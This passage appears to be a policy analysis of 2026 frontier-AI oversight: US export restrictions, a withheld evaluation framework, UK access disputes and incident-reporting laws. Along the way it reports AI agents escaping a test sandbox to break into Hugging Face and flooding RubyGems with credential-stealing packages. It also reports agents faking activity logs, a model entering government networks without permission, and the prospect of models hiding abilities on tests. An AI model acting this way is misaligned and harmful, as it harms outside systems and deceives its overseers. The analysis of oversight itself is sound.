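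By the government's account, this binding limit was based on an assessment of a model, so it is the closest case to what advocates of visibility had described. It went less smoothly than they had hoped. American officials had already had early access. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, UK AISI and others on thousands of hours of red-teaming in the weeks before it launched Fable 5. Officials do not seem to have objected then. The decisive information apparently reached them from another company after the launch.

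The case also shows how disruptive a mistaken alarm could be. Fable 5, a commercial product, had reached hundreds of millions of people by Anthropic's count. If the jailbreak was as minor as the company claimed, the government took the model away from all of them without preventing much harm. If it was serious, 18 days may have given Anthropic time to repair its safeguards. But the government could easily reverse its decision because the models ran on machines that Anthropic and its partners controlled, whereas it could not have recalled a model whose weights anyone could download.

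Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Several members of Congress had similar concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to all. In a letter dated six days after the restriction, lawmakers called it a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole American industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

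Lutnick demanded this licence ten days after Trump signed an order that appeared to rule licensing out. The demand did not legally contradict the order, because Trump wrote only that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, and he left agencies' powers under other laws intact. But the restriction put pressure on companies to follow the order's voluntary process. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

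OpenAI went through a milder version of this. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company privately agreed to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, companies may well cooperate more readily, but they may also become less willing to report jailbreaks in their own models, the disincentive Kolt and colleagues had worried about.

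### A finished framework that nobody could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted by Protect Democracy).

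The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, groups from both left and right were asking for its release. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the big AI companies had read the framework, but officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer therefore had to plan a release without knowing the review terms that its largest competitors had already read.

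On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of participants and the rules for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests and thresholds. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that nearly all the substance was blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

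TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation need secrecy. This is convincing for the tests themselves. A company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to hide an ability by failing, and an enemy could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. UK AISI keeps many of its tasks private too, though it publishes scores and describes its methods. It is much harder to see how an attacker could use the unclassified terms on which companies take part.

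Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made a broader case for informal cooperation on 1 October. He warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to protect critical infrastructure and compete with China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Such cooperation doesn't require hiding the rules from Congress or from companies that might want to join, although companies tend to be more candid when their secrets are safe.

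Secrecy matters more because one agency holds so much authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's software failed to bring out a model's full ability, as happened to testers with the early version of o1, the agency might wrongly classify the model as harmless, and no outside expert would have a chance to notice the error.

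Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or utility could tell whether it qualified.

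The research centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already has contracts with them. They would probably be more reliable at catching technical mistakes than at challenging a decision their sponsor wanted to make. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, and the review can last at most 30 days.

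A more basic limitation is that the order requires tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not mention what a model does unasked. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators can't know whether the government's review checks for behaviour like this.

### Britain loses early access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after Trump met Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

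Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. There is some sense in this, because if a model can find weaknesses in American networks, every additional organisation with access adds a risk of theft or leaks. UK AISI's containment had failed in July, when an agent in one of its tests targeted a real software project. But UK AISI also had more money and staff than CAISI, so the delay held back testers who might have found something the American government's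 own staff had missed.

The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", because the companies were American. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 only partly fits this, because UK AISI helped test that model's safeguards before its launch in June. American officials may have gone first. The June order doesn't mention foreign governments, so neither the companies nor the British could have learned of such a policy from it.

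The White House reportedly dropped the request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is more than half the length of the longest review the June order allows, and a model might go on sale before a second government could finish its tests.

The British government had no legal means of objecting. Its access had always depended on promises from companies, nearly all of them American. Anthropic had a good reason to comply with the White House, since it had lost the use of two models in June, and Britain could offer no comparable incentive.

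A British law requiring early access would help if a company were merely reluctant to share its model, but much less if the US government forbade it to. Lutnick's June letter, read literally, already covered British officials because it applied to every foreign national. If an American export ban conflicted with a British testing law, a company would probably have to obey the ban and delay its British launch. Britain could then keep the model off its own market, but it still would not know what the model could do.

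### The October demand for incident reports

On 9 October the administration announced that all AI companies must report security incidents to the government and fix their causes. It acted after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had accessed government networks without permission, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). An interagency body, the Superintelligence Force, would oversee the reports. AiSeek is a news-summary site, so its description of the rules is less reliable than an official text would be.

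The demand's legal force is doubtful. AiSeek reports that the administration did not specify penalties or explain how it would enforce the rules. The June order can't fill these gaps, because its framework is voluntary and it contains no duty to report incidents. A president's announcement alone does not make it a crime to withhold a report, so officials would need a law such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act. They would then face the old dispute about whether questions to AI companies serve the national defence.

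Even so, companies may obey. They saw in June how quickly the Commerce Department could act, and many want government contracts. They could also reasonably fear that officials would treat a hidden incident more harshly than a reported one. But an informal demand doesn't specify what counts as an incident or how quickly a company must report it. A cautious company might report every odd lab result, while another might report only a break-in that outsiders had already noticed.

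The demand fills a gap in the June order. A 30-day test happens before release and looks for one kind of ability. An incident report can reveal how a model behaved in the company's laboratory or when a customer used it, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Officials learned of the intrusion into their own networks because Anthropic told them.

It was also unclear which part of the government would have the expertise to use the reports. Geller (2026) reported on 5 October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that the White House's new AI task force did not include CISA, one of the three lead agencies in the June order. CISA works with critical infrastructure operators and had helped with the hacking tests of o1.

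On 14 October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, were urging the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory. The White House had announced compulsory incident reports five days earlier, but both senators evidently thought the federal government still lacked binding rules. California, by contrast, already required incident reports by statute.

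## Reporting duties written into statute

When the White House demanded incident reports in October 2026, California had required them by law for nine months. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and the European Union had a broader one. These laws made permanent the kind of reporting duty that had lapsed at the federal level in January 2025.

### What companies must tell, and to whom

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as large developers and have most of the duties.

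A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results and protects unreleased model weights. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escape from human control. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

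Developers send some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, but the public gets an anonymised summary of them once a year, starting in January 2027.

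The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company must also report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it fails to. The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and this protection may deter a rich company more than the fine does.

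New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules.

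Large developers must also file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held companies, owners. Officials would therefore learn much less from it than from the notices of planned training runs that Biden wanted.

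Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315's framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028. From then on, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. They must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

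The EU AI Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a model during training, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. The company must also document how it trained and tested the model, give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training data.

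| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
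| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million.

### Duties to inform and duties to act

Most of SB 53 is about information. It does require a large developer to act, by following its own framework, but the company writes that framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can't reject a framework, order a test or hold back a release. The auditors in Illinois will also measure a company against its own framework, so a company with a weak one could still pass.

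An early dispute showed that a framework a company writes for itself may be hard to enforce. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), published by the small website Intelligibberish, reports that in February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". If that defence works, a vague framework will protect a company better than a precise one.

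The EU Act also requires companies above its threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it allows the Commission to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is the only one of the four laws that clearly contains a binding limit on a model's release.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators dropped that requirement. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

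### The break-in that California did not have to hear about

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

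According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

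KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears to cover only tests of whether a model will deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that it involved deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Later in August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The case for a mandatory report therefore became stronger after Snow spoke, although the requirement about catastrophic risk would still be hard to satisfy.

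That requirement is also circular. A company has to report an incident only after deciding that it reveals a catastrophic risk, but officials need the report to make that judgement themselves. Even from a report, they would have learned little. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the company was using the model internally, which is less than OpenAI included in its voluntary public account.

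OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But it isn't certain that the Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" probably means physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

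The Act may also not apply to a model that a company never puts on the European market. An unreleased model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI thinks its involvement was the likelier reason for a duty to report. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. An incident involving only internal models might therefore go unreported in Europe too.

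LawAI wants California to base the duty on events a company can observe, such as the theft of unreleased weights or an attack by a model acting on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. It would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model used more than 10^26 operations. LawAI would also let officials compel records and testimony, because a developer can currently limit what its quarterly summaries reveal by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The law therefore still creates the incentive to test less that Mulani and Whittlestone warned about in 2023.

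The state has not published a count of incident reports because the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state does not appear to have publicly fined anyone under the law by early December.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). With a subpoena he could demand far more than the brief description that SB 53 requires. On 16 November he sued, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI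 over hacking risks*).

### Whether earlier information shaped the laws

There is little sign that government tests or the 2024 American survey influenced these laws. In SB 53's formal findings, the legislature cited *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after his veto, and testimony from hearings. It also noted that major developers already published safety frameworks. The findings do not mention tests by UK AISI or US AISI, or reports under the Defense Production Act.

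The California report lists empirical research, historical analysis, modelling and simulations among its evidence. Published government tests could count as empirical research, so they may have had some indirect influence. The survey answers could hardly have had any, because federal officials had to keep them confidential. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, credited the working group behind the report for SB 53's transparency rules.

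Britain's institute and the BIS survey could have had little influence on the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a month after Britain founded the institute and before BIS sent out the survey.

Biden's order probably influenced how legislators drafted the American laws. California used his threshold of 10^26 operations and counted fine-tuning towards it, as BIS had proposed in its draft rule. Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to US AISI, was also one of four experts who advised California on the new rules it proposed in November 2026. However, lawmakers cited no findings from the federal effort in SB 53.

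SB 53 is an attempt to gather information first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policies. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* welcomed more evidence but complained that the California report's recommendations "stop one step short of guardrails".

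The Hugging Face attack led to faster change. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to plan new safety measures, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also told them to speed up work on two new laws that set standards for the outside organisations and auditors that assess AI models.

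Governor Newsom's administration published its AI safety recommendations on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, it could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

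Information therefore led to proposed binding limits within about four months, but officials had not obtained it through a reporting duty or a government test. Hugging Face detected the break-in, OpenAI chose to describe its part, and METR investigated on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company that failed to notice, California might have had no reason to change its law.

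Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would have given officials more tools, including audits and a required means of shutting models down. It is less clear whether these would have prevented the attack, because the failure occurred in OpenAI's internal testing and the company hadn't expected it.

### Britain's promised law

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, the new government said in that July's King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. Hersey reported that in November UK AISI was still expecting statutory powers.

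The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, which would have required companies to hand over large models for testing. They wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay because Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The government announced unspecified legislative changes in October 2026, but UK AISI still had no statutory powers that November.

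Combining safety with copyright probably made the law harder to pass, because copyright sets AI companies against publishers, musicians and film-makers. A short law on early access would have affected only a few companies, some of which were already cooperating.

Data on model releases make the fear of losing companies easier to examine. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI paper, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their US release. Meta did this most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

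The study counts 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law caused most of the regulatory problems, particularly its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. The EU and Britain have similar data protection laws. But EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how the rules applied to language models, so uncertainty about a law may matter as much as its content.

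The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's rules for general models applied for just ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers also compared each release date with the American one, so they could not detect whether a company had held back a model everywhere while it dealt with European rules.

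British users had so far lost little from the delays, which never kept them from the model ranked highest at the time. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus when it was ranked highest. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market, though they offered several models only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

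These results weaken the case for postponing a British law that only requires companies to share information. They are less useful for judging a law that would let officials block a release, because companies might react quite differently to that power. The study's data ended before the Commission gained such a power in August 2026.
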